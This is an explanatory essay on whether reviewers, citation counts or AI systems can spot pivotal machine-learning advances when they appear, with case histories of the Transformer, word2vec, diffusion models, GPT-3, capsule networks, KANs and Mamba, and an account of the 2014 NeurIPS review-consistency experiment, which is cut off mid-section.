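# Can anyone recognize a pivotal AI capability advance when it is published?

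## What counts as a pivotal capability advance, and what would recognizing one mean?

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data. Its researchers write tens of thousands of papers a year. Most of these report a modest improvement, a new application or a measurement. A handful have changed what AI systems can do. The usual example is the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Researchers have tested whether authors, peer reviewers or AI systems can pick out such a paper when it appears, rather than years later, and whether citation counts can be used to do so.

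The answer matters most for safety. Once a method is public, anyone with the skill and the hardware can use it, including people who want to do harm. Governments and AI companies can prepare for misuse, for instance by testing what existing models can do with the new method, but only between publication and wide use. An early-warning monitor is a person, institution or system that watches research for advances that could be dangerous and alerts those who can act. Its alert is of little use if it comes after the leading laboratories have built the method into their models.

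### How a result becomes public

Machine-learning results often first appear as preprints, which are papers posted online before any review. The main venues after that are conferences, not journals. The three biggest general conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

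At each conference, several reviewers read and score a submission, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML expects its area chairs to judge how important a submission is relative to earlier work. Scores alone do not decide the outcome. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), strong support from an area chair led the chairs to accept some papers that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some with high ratings.

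Most accepted papers become posters, which the authors stand beside and explain. Some become "spotlights", and a very few become "orals", which are talks. The certification company AI CERTs gives the NeurIPS 2025 split as 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, so about one submission in 280 became an oral. At ICML the same year, the rate was about one in 112, based on the 108 orals in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. An oral is close to the strongest endorsement a conference can give a paper before other people have had much time to use the result.

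For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set an abstract deadline of 4 May, sent authors their decisions on 24 September, and scheduled the opening for 6 December. A monitor that waits for acceptance therefore loses nearly five months, or more if the preprint came out before the deadline.

Conferences also receive far more papers than they used to. ICML submissions rose from 1,676 in 2017 to 12,107 in 2025, and NeurIPS submissions from 3,240 to 21,575, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025). ICML submissions doubled again the next year to 24,661, of which 6,552 were accepted (ICML, 2026). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, accepted 5,355 and needed 18,054 reviewers. The only figure for ICLR 2027 is an unofficial one of about 60,000, from a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026), who also reproduced a claim that this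 exceeds all the conference's earlier years combined. If that is right, submissions grew this much despite new limits of 20 papers per author and one paper for newcomers without an experienced co-author.

More papers do not necessarily mean more ideas. ICLR's chairs, explaining those limits, write that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot check the claims in them. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers that vary one theme slightly. If important advances have not grown in step with submissions, and nothing suggests that they have, each one is now among many more papers.

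### Ranking, detecting and judging danger

A pivotal capability advance is a new method or finding without which a large later rise in what AI systems can do would have come much later or at much higher cost. This counterfactual definition applies to the method or finding, not to the paper that reports it. If two groups publish the same idea a month apart, the idea may be pivotal even though removing just one of the papers would have made little difference.

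"Large" and "much" are open to dispute, but estimates of past gains help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 the switch in language models from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to its successor, the Transformer, had cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 352. The Chinchilla result, a 2022 finding about how to balance a model's size against its training data, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Over the same era the computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer was worth roughly four years of budget growth and the Chinchilla result about eleven months. The Transformer is pivotal on any reading, while the Chinchilla result is a borderline case. The exact factors deserve little trust because they are extrapolated from very small models,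 but the two changes account for 88% of all the progress the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

"Recognizing" an advance like this can mean at least three jobs, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

Ranking means putting papers in order of their later influence. Most research on the subject tests ranking, because every paper has a citation count. Detecting means finding the very few papers that change what AI can do, without also flagging a large share of the literature. Judging danger means deciding whether an advance could do serious harm, which takes knowledge that is mostly not in the paper, such as who could use the method and what defences exist. Two methods might cut training costs equally but differ in danger, if one is for systems that translate documents and the other is for systems that break into computers.

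Institutions blur these jobs too. NeurIPS (2026) invited people to teach the "2026 equivalents of the Transformer, the reparameterization trick, or LLM judges", meaning any technical idea that had underpinned a large set of papers in the past year. This is a test of influence, and an idea can pass it only after it has spread. The examples also group the Transformer with LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output and are mainly a way of measuring what AI can do. ICLR's chairs describe reviewing as a judgment of correctness and significance, and a paper can score highly on both whether or not it is dangerous.

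### How to measure importance

The usual stand-in for a paper's importance is its citation impact, how often later papers cite it. Citations are easy to count and very unevenly spread. Su and colleagues followed 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 for 16 months and found an average of 14.73 citations, but half the papers had about four or fewer and the most cited had 979. Citation counts therefore single out a small group of papers, but these may not be the ones that advanced capabilities. A paper that releases a dataset can collect a citation from everyone who uses the data, even if the data never makes any system more capable.

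Citation counts can misrank even papers that plainly mattered. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) give the counts for two papers from 2014. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced a way to train one network to produce data and another to tell it from the real thing, had more than 85,000 citations. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which showed how to turn one string of words into another, had more than 27,000. But Belgrave and colleagues credit the second paper with laying the foundation for later attention-based models and so for today's large language models.

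Both papers won a test-of-time award, which a conference gives about ten years later to a paper that proved influential. The award is a better guide than a raw count because experts weigh the whole record, but it comes far too late to serve as a warning, and conferences deliberately give very few. NeurIPS had to make an exception in 2024 to honour two papers. Under its normal practice only one would have won, and a study that used the award to identify pivotal papers would have classed the other as ordinary. A conference also gives the award only to papers it published, so a submission it rejected can never win there, however influential the idea becomes.

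Adoption in leading models is stronger evidence, since a developer who spends heavily on training has reason to use what works. But adoption shows only that a method helps, not how much. Current language models commonly use rotary position encodings (which represent each word's position in the text), a rescaling step called RMSNorm and an activation function called SwiGLU. Gundlach and colleagues tested components of this kind by changing one at a time in a small Transformer. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Savings of that size are well worth having for a developer, but the field would have advanced without any single one of these components.

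The compute-equivalent gain is the measure that comes closest to the definition of a pivotal advance. If an old method needs an amount of computing power C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the computing power. The measure isolates algorithmic progress, which is improvement from better methods rather than from more computing power or data.

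The weakness is that f depends on C. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small LSTMs with small Transformers, the Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a lenient target for how well the model predicts text and 29 at a stricter one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2017, the gain was about 77. A method whose gain changes with computing power, usually by growing, is a scale-dependent improvement, and a single number for its gain means little unless the scale is also given.

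Gains from separate changes do not simply multiply. Multiplying the individual gains of the changes that the study tested predicts a combined factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the researchers measured a factor of 7.9. Progress can also look exponential when compared with one old method and be zero when compared with another. If the old method cannot reach the target at all, there is no ratio to compute, so the measure does not work for wholly new abilities, which are what a monitor would most want to hear about.

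### What the success rates mean

Studies of ranking usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of values move together. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. Studies of detection need other terms, as a small example shows.

A reader can rank papers well overall and still miss most of the pivotal ones. If ten of 1,000 papers are pivotal, the base rate, or the share of all papers that are pivotal, is 1%, which is surely far higher than in real life. Suppose a reader sorts these papers flawlessly into a better half and a worse half but orders each half at random. The correlation between this ordering and the true one is about 0.75, which would be a superb result in a forecasting study. But if the reader flags the top 100 papers, only about two of the ten pivotal ones will be among them. The reader's sensitivity, or the share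 of pivotal papers flagged, is therefore about 20%.

A second reader is worse at ranking ordinary papers but good at spotting exceptional ones. This reader flags eight of the ten pivotal papers, a sensitivity of 80%, and 99 of the 990 ordinary ones. The false-positive rate, the share of ordinary papers flagged by mistake, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged papers that are pivotal, is only 7.5%, or eight out of 107. If the thousand papers included one pivotal paper instead of ten, the same skill would give a precision below 1%, because there would be fewer pivotal papers to find.

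### The missing rejections

Researchers like to tell stories about important papers that reviewers rejected. Even if each story is true, together they don't show that experts cannot recognize importance, because the examples are chosen in hindsight. People who compile them start with papers that turned out to matter and look back at how reviewers treated them, which leaves out the papers that reviewers were right to reject.

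ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in 2026. Imagine that five of them prove pivotal by 2036. An article about those five would look damning, and nobody would write one about the other 8,403. To judge the reviewers, one would also have to know how many pivotal papers were among the 5,355 that they accepted. If there were 45, reviewers caught nine in ten; if there were five, they caught half. The list of rejected masterpieces is identical in both cases. (Even with 45, fewer than one accepted paper in a hundred would be pivotal, so acceptance on its own would make a hopeless alarm.)

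Such lists can also make reviewers look better than they were. If a rejection led the authors to drop a good idea and nobody else took it up, the idea won't appear on any list. People who say they saw an advance coming benefit from the same bias, because their other predictions tend to go unmentioned.

A fair study selects its papers before anyone knows how they turned out, and then counts all of them. This is easier with ICLR than with most venues, because ICLR keeps rejected submissions public, with the authors' names, after the review ends. A prospective test is even better, because people or AI systems commit to their predictions before the outcome exists, so neither hindsight nor a leaked answer can help them. However, the results take a year or two if the outcome is early citations, and ten years if it is a test-of-time award.

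## How were landmark machine-learning papers received when they appeared?

Case histories chosen in hindsight can show what people noticed and missed in a paper when it was new, but they cannot give a success rate. The Transformer, word2vec, diffusion models and GPT-3 later proved important. Capsule networks and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks drew far more excitement than their use has so far justified. Mamba, the seventh case, is harder to classify because a conference rejected the paper, but companies then built parts of its design into their models.

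### The Transformer

In early 2017, recurrent neural networks such as the LSTM dominated machine translation. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a summary of the words so far. It cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of graphics chips (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once.

Many of these systems also had an attention mechanism, which let the network look back at any word of the original sentence while it translated. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) points out that attention existed before the Transformer. Other groups had even tried self-attention, in which the words of a single sentence attend to one another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that dropped recurrence and relied on attention throughout.

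For every word, the Transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query with the keys of all the words to get a relevance score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Here d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that one word takes nearly all the weight, which would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The calculation handles all the words of a training sentence at once and links any two in one step, whereas a recurrent network has to pass information through every word in between. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, self-attention needs on the order of n²d calculations and a recurrent layer nd².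 Self-attention therefore needs fewer calculations when n is smaller than d, which was 512 in the smaller of the two main models.

Most of the evidence came from translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, which combines several models. The smaller model scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs, with about a twenty-third of the computation used to train that ensemble. From English to French, the smaller model scored 38.1, below several older systems, but the larger model set a record there too.

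There was little evidence that the Transformer could do anything besides translate. Vaswani and colleagues tried it on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Trained on a small dataset, it scored 91.3, close to the best comparable system's 91.7. With more data it reached 92.7, while the best parser of any kind had 93.3. These were good results for a design that the researchers had barely adjusted to the task, but they gave little indication of the advances that followed. The most important clue may have been in a table of variants. Cutting the network from six layers to two lowered its translation score (BLEU) on a development test from 25.8 to 23.7, and the largest version scored 26.4. Vaswani and colleagues remarked only that bigger models are better, "as expected".

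NIPS (now NeurIPS) accepted *Attention is All you Need* (2017) and put its three reviews online. The first reviewer called the paper "a clear accept" and expected a significant effect on language processing "almost instantly". This reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing the model and found none of its individual techniques strikingly new. The reviewer thought the achievement was to combine them and get the details right.

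The second reviewer was favourable but more reserved. Unlike the first, this reviewer considered the architecture entirely novel. The reviewer praised the shorter training time and better scores, then asked for a formal definition of one component, significance tests, and a check on long sentences, where the design should have had an advantage. The third reviewer wrote only four sentences, which called the paper easy to follow and the setup clear enough to replicate, and expressed hope for "a more in depth version".

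The first review is the best evidence that someone recognized the Transformer early, but its forecast rested partly on attention that the paper was already getting. The preprint had been public since June, and the reviewer wrote that the work was "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to replicate it. The forecast was also about language processing, and none of the three reviewers mentioned images, general-purpose systems or what might happen with a much larger model.

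Niki Parmar, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", remembers its reviews as one positive, one extremely positive and one that amounted to "This is OK". NIPS accepted the paper as a poster and gave that year's best-paper awards to other work. But at the four-hour poster session on 6 December, there was still a crowd when security staff asked the authors to leave. Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, came over to praise the paper's design, which would soon replace the LSTM.

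### What Google and OpenAI made of it

Some people at Google doubted the idea behind "Attention Is All You Need" before the paper was written. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, recalls that people raised their eyebrows because the idea discarded all the existing designs. His father, a well-known computational linguist, also did not entirely agree with him. When another author, Llion Jones, described the project to his colleague Mat Kelcey, Kelcey said he wasn't sure it would work. He has since called this "basically the biggest incorrect prediction of my life".

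Scepticism about the Transformer was reasonable at the time. Uszkoreit says that the early versions translated no better than an LSTM. They improved sharply only after Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most experienced engineers, overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined it and wrote his own version of the code. If he had not overheard that conversation, the team might have published a mediocre result that gave readers good reason to dismiss a sound idea.

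Some of the authors did expect more than better translation. Ashish Vaswani remembers telling the team's intern, Aidan Gomez, late one night before the deadline that the work would go beyond translation and that speech, sound and vision needed a single design. At an event that NVIDIA reported on in 2024, one of the authors said this ambition had been there "on day zero". These recollections would be weak evidence by themselves, but documents from the time support them. The project's first design document was titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". The published paper ends with a plan to extend the method to "images, audio and video", a passage that Uszkoreit says the team obsessed over. The same month, seven of the eight authors also posted *One Model To Learn Them All*, which describes a single network (not a pure Transformer) trained on images,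 speech and text together.

However, an ambition is weaker than a prediction. Many researchers hope their method will prove general, and Vaswani and colleagues reported no results on images or sound in that paper. A reader who took every such closing paragraph seriously would expect far more breakthroughs than actually occur.

Google's senior managers showed no special interest in the Transformer, by the authors' account. Around the time the paper was published, Shazeer proposed to executives that Google abandon its search index and train a huge Transformer instead. Even Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author, thought this was ridiculous. Google used the Transformer in its translation service from 2018 and in BERT, a language model it introduced that year and began applying to search in 2019. But it did not commit to the much larger systems Shazeer had in mind.

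OpenAI moved faster. Soon after the 2017 Transformer paper appeared, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief researcher, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work with the design. The result was the first GPT model, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transformers* dates to 11 June 2018, almost exactly a year after the preprint. Radford and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapted it to a range of language tasks, an approach that isn't in that paper.

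OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he doubts that anyone at Google realized what the Transformer meant. Uszkoreit disagrees. He says it was evident to the team that Transformers could do remarkable things, and that Google could probably have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. He thinks the company failed to act on what its own people had seen. Both men have reasons to prefer their version. If Uszkoreit is right, an early-warning monitor could have found the right experts and still been ignored by those with the authority to act.

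The Transformer's importance was thus recognized only in part. Within months, specialists knew that it translated better and trained faster, and at least one reviewer expected the rest of language processing to follow. Its developers hoped it could also serve as a basis for general-purpose systems, and OpenAI was researching that possibility. Someone monitoring the field in the summer of 2017 would have had good grounds to flag the paper as important for language technology, but almost none to flag it as dangerous. The first experiments were also too small to show how large the gain would become.

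### Word2vec

Word2vec turns words into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. In its "skip-gram" form, a simple network learns to predict the words that appear near a given word, and the vectors are a by-product of that training. Surprisingly, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

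Accounts of how word2vec was received often mix up its two main papers. The first, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues), appeared online on 16 January 2013. Tomas Mikolov says that the first ICLR conference rejected it, in remarks published by CIIRC, the Prague research institute where he leads a team. The bibliography database dblp lists it as a workshop poster at the same conference, so ICLR seems to have rejected it for the main programme but accepted it for the workshop. *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, a post on CSPaper's peer-review forum, reports ratings of "strong reject", but it confuses the rejected paper with the later prize-winning one, so its details deserve little trust.

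The second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, made training faster and extended the method to phrases. NIPS accepted it later in 2013, and the reviews were favourable but not very enthusiastic. One reviewer called it a good paper and thought the speed-up alone justified it. Another found all three of its improvements "somewhat ad-hoc". The third judged the quality "above average" and the contributions not "significantly original", but found the vector arithmetic impressive and thought it seemed worth pursuing.

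Two of the reviewers called the paper's comparison of its vectors with those from older methods misleading or unfair, because the new method had learned from as much as 30 times more text. They were correct in the narrow sense that the experiment could not show that word2vec learned more from the same data. The authors replied that this was beside the point. In their view, the method's main advantage was that it was fast enough to use far more text, so anyone who simply wanted the best vectors should choose it. The objection looks different today because later progress in language models came largely from methods that could use more data and computing power.

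In 2023 the second paper won the NeurIPS test-of-time award. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* that it had been cited more than 40,000 times and had helped start a new era in language processing. Mikolov said the original rejection had made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict impact.

Word2vec gained recognition sooner than the ten years between paper and prize suggest. NIPS accepted the second paper within a year of the first preprint, and a group at Stanford published a popular rival called GloVe in 2014. It is also unclear whether the field would have developed very differently without word2vec. Mikolov believes that large neural language models would have developed more slowly. Richard Socher, who co-wrote the GloVe paper, has said that many such ideas were "in the air". If another group would have published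 something equivalent a year later, word2vec was very influential but not indispensable, and the ICLR reviewers' mistake did the field little harm.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models really did take a long time to gain recognition. In March 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues posted *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, which ICML accepted. Their method repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit.

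In the notation that later papers use, each step of the noising process is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε

where x_t is the image after t steps, ε is fresh random noise and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise to add. The approach had an attractive mathematical basis, and it let researchers estimate the probability that the model assigns to an image, which some rival methods could not do. But the pictures were unimpressive, and making one took a great many steps. Generative adversarial networks, then a year old, produced sharper images in a single pass. Most researchers who wanted to generate pictures worked on those.

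Interest returned by another route. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon described a related method, which also starts from noise and moves gradually towards a realistic image, and NeurIPS made their paper an oral. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel posted *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples, and then they showed it. A large part of their success came from a simpler training objective. The network sees a noisy image and guesses the noise, and training reduces the squared error of the guess:

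‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's guess. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, they reported a record score for realism. A year later OpenAI researchers published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, and by August 2022 anyone with a good home computer could run Stable Diffusion, an image generator of this type.

The idea therefore took about five years to produce competitive pictures and seven to reach the public. There is no well-known forecast of either from 2015. It would be harsh to blame readers of the time, who would have had to guess that better network designs, a simpler objective and enough computing power would come along to make the method work. ICML accepted the paper, which is about as much as the evidence justified. Even with ten years of hindsight, ICML gave its 2025 test-of-time award for the papers of 2015 to batch normalization, a technique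 that makes networks easier to train, rather than to this paper.

### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper drew a great deal of attention as soon as it appeared as a preprint in late May 2020, and informed readers disagreed about it. The paper describes a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. The main finding was that the model could attempt a new task after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, without further training. With this method, it did well on many tests and poorly on some.

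One of the first detailed reactions to the GPT-3 paper was "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", a post by nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning. He had written at length about Transformers, used GPT-2 enthusiastically and ran a Tumblr bot built on it. He complained that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" and continued an approach that several groups had been following for over a year, which was an accurate description of the method.

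In the argument that followed about what a paper has to show, one commenter called nostalgebraist "basically Reviewer #3", meaning the stereotypical reviewer who picks at small faults and misses the point. Nostalgebraist replied by asking what the commenter thought the main significance was. He could see a case for the flexibility of a model that learns from a few examples, but he did not think the paper had demonstrated its practical value. By contrast, he said, the value of Google's BERT had been very clear from its paper, because it was obviously a better way to do tasks that people already cared about.

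The independent writer Gwern Branwen came to the opposite conclusion about the model. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) argued that GPT-3 was strong evidence that neural networks keep gaining abilities as they grow, with no sign yet that the gains were running out. If so, the model was important because it was "just bigger". But he also urged people to read samples of the model's writing, because the paper and its benchmark graphs did not give a good sense of what working with it was like.

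So the optimist and the sceptic agreed that the strongest evidence was outside the paper. This matters for a monitor, because a reader with only the text, human or machine, would have lacked the experience that convinced Gwern.

AIhub's *Congratulations to the NeurIPS2020 award winners* (2020) lists the GPT-3 paper among the best-paper winners at NeurIPS that December. Ho and colleagues presented their diffusion paper at the same conference, and it won no award. The prize for GPT-3 is a clear case of official recognition within seven months, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the judges had more evidence than the paper's first readers in May, because OpenAI had started to give outside users access in June and their experiments had spread widely online by the summer. Altman himself complained in July that the hype was "way too much".

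Nostalgebraist's view had changed somewhat eighteen months later, when he wrote in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that nearly everyone seemed either too impressed by the growth of these models or not impressed enough.

### Capsule networks and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Any account of overlooked papers should also consider celebrated ones. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton posted *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* in October 2017, after the Transformer preprint but before the NIPS conference that accepted both papers. Hinton was already one of the most famous people in the field, and he had argued for years that standard image-recognition networks were badly designed. *Wired* and *The New York Times* both covered the new approach within weeks, while the Transformer received no comparable coverage.

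A capsule is a small group of neurons that together describe one object or part of an object. The length of its output vector represents the probability that the object or part is present, and the vector's direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule predicts what the larger objects in the picture should look like, and the network strengthens the connections between capsules whose predictions agree. For instance, a capsule for a nose and one for a mouth should predict the same position for the face.

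"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" reported good results on simple images. A small capsule network misread only 0.25% of the handwritten digits in a standard test and separated overlapping digits better than a conventional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the error rate was 10.6%. The paper acknowledged that conventional networks had done about as well when they were first tried on those images, and argued that capsules deserved time to mature, as rival methods had.

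In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues compared five methods of routing, the central step in capsule networks, and found that they often did worse than connecting the capsules uniformly or at random. Google's Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported the same year that capsule networks ran poorly on hardware and software built for conventional designs. In 2023 Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues published *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. Researchers have published many variations, but nine years on, capsules have not displaced the designs they were meant to replace.

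Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, had an even faster start. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues posted the paper on 30 April 2024 and presented KANs as a promising alternative to the multilayer perceptron, one of the most basic components of neural networks and a part of every Transformer. A perceptron layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In a KAN, every connection has a curve of its own, and the network learns the curves. The name comes from a theorem of the 1950s, which states that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

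f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

with p running from 1 to n and q from 0 to 2n. Replacing a component that is in nearly every model would be a big deal, and within days people were discussing the paper widely and posting their own versions of the code. ICLR later made it an oral.

The excitement about KANs went beyond the paper's evidence, which came from small problems in mathematics and physics. On these problems, KANs reached high accuracy with few parameters, and the curves they learned could sometimes be read as formulas. Liu and colleagues also warned that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than perceptrons with the same number of parameters.

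Less than three months after the preprint, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang published *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*. They gave KANs and multilayer perceptrons the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation, then tested them on images, sound, text, general machine-learning problems and formulas. The perceptrons generally did better, except on the formulas. Most of the KAN's advantage on formulas came from the type of curve it used, and a perceptron with similar curves could match it. Researchers have used KANs in scientific modelling, but the major open language models of 2025 still used perceptrons.

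The excitement in these two cases wasn't necessarily foolish. Both papers had a new idea and sound experiments, and both described their own limits. Nobody can be certain that they were false alarms, either. The diffusion paper would have looked like a dead end in 2018, three years after its publication, and KANs are less than three years old. Still, fame and early enthusiasm were poor evidence here, and people learned more about KANs in three months from a well-controlled comparison that needed few resources than from all the discussion.

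### Mamba

Albert Gu and Tri Dao posted *Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces* on 1 December 2023. It addresses the main weakness of the Transformer, that the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba goes back to the older idea of a running summary, which the network updates word by word:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

where h_t is the summary after word t and x_t is the current input. In earlier models of this family, the rules for updating the summary were the same for every word. Mamba adjusts them to the word it is reading, so it can store an important name and let a filler word pass. Gu and Dao also found a way to run this efficiently on GPUs. They reported that a model with about three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text up to five times faster than a Transformer.

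Researchers quickly took up the idea in "Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces", and many were surprised when ICLR rejected the paper in January 2024. Reviewers had scored it 8, 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. The objections included a missing benchmark for long sequences and too much reliance on a measure of how well the model predicts text. That October, the new Conference on Language Modeling gave the paper an outstanding-paper award.

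Later evidence partly supports the reviewers who were cautious about Mamba, so this is less clearly another blunder than it looks. In June 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with eight billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Pure Mamba models fell behind Transformers on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it, because a running summary of fixed size cannot keep everything. A hybrid of mostly Mamba layers made up for that with a few attention layers, and beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tests.

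Companies have also adopted hybrids of Mamba and the Transformer. AI21 Labs released one called Jamba in March 2024, four months after the Mamba preprint, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 followed in late 2025. People who said in December 2023 that Mamba would replace the Transformer were wrong, and so was anyone who took the paper's rejection to mean that it was unimportant. It is still unclear whether Mamba is pivotal. It reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but other methods do this too, and the developers of the strongest models rarely publish their designs, so it is hard to know whether they use it.

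### What seven cases can show

| Work | First public | Early reception | Who judged it better at the time | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | January 2013 | ICLR rejected the first paper; NIPS accepted the second with modest praise | Its authors, who saw the value of speed | Rivals within two years; test-of-time award after ten |
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | ICML accepted the paper; few followed it up | No well-known forecast | Competitive images after five years, mass use after seven |
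| Transformer | June 2017 | Poster; one of three reviewers expected a rapid effect on language processing | Some of its authors; Sutskever | First GPT model after one year |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | Press coverage within weeks | Anyone who weighed the weak result on photographs | No wide use after nine years |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Informed readers split; best-paper award after seven months | Gwern | ChatGPT after two and a half years |
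| Mamba | December 2023 | Quick uptake by researchers; ICLR rejected it | Two reviewers who scored it 8 | Hybrid models from four months on |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | April 2024 | Great excitement online; ICLR oral | Yu and colleagues, with a matched comparison | Some use in scientific modelling |

Seven cases are enough to disprove the claim that reviewers always miss important work. One reviewer foresaw a good part of the Transformer's future, and a NeurIPS committee honoured GPT-3 within months. The cases also show that expert acclaim does not guarantee wide adoption, since experts praised capsule networks but few people use them.

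These four cases are far too few to show how often experts recognize important work. On a generous count, the conferences recognized two of the papers, the Transformer and GPT-3, and missed word2vec and diffusion. Famous papers are not a random sample of pivotal papers, but even if these four were, two successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%.

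*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists several embarrassing review decisions. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR initially rejected Adam, the training algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues later used for the Transformer, but reversed its decision. It also rejected distributed Shampoo, a training algorithm that later won a competition.

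The paper's most informative example is a submission that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. Its senior author says the main contributions barely changed in between. The example is more informative than the others because two groups of experts judged nearly the same work very differently within months, so we don't have to wait years to see who was right.

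## Can peer reviewers tell which papers will matter?

In 2014 NeurIPS tested whether its reviewers agree with one another. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the year's 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Seven years later, to test whether the papers reviewers prefer turn out to matter more, they looked up how often other researchers had cited that year's papers, including many that the conference had rejected.

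### The 2014 experiment

Four of the 170 chosen papers dropped out before a decision. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 of the other 166 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 26%. Most of the agreement was about which papers to reject. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

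If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, and each would have rejected three-quarters of the other's choices. The real committees were therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Because the sample was small, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives a range of 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that an independent rerun of the conference would have kept. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, also knew which papers had two committees and may have been slightly kinder to those papers.

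To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence treated every score as the sum of three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

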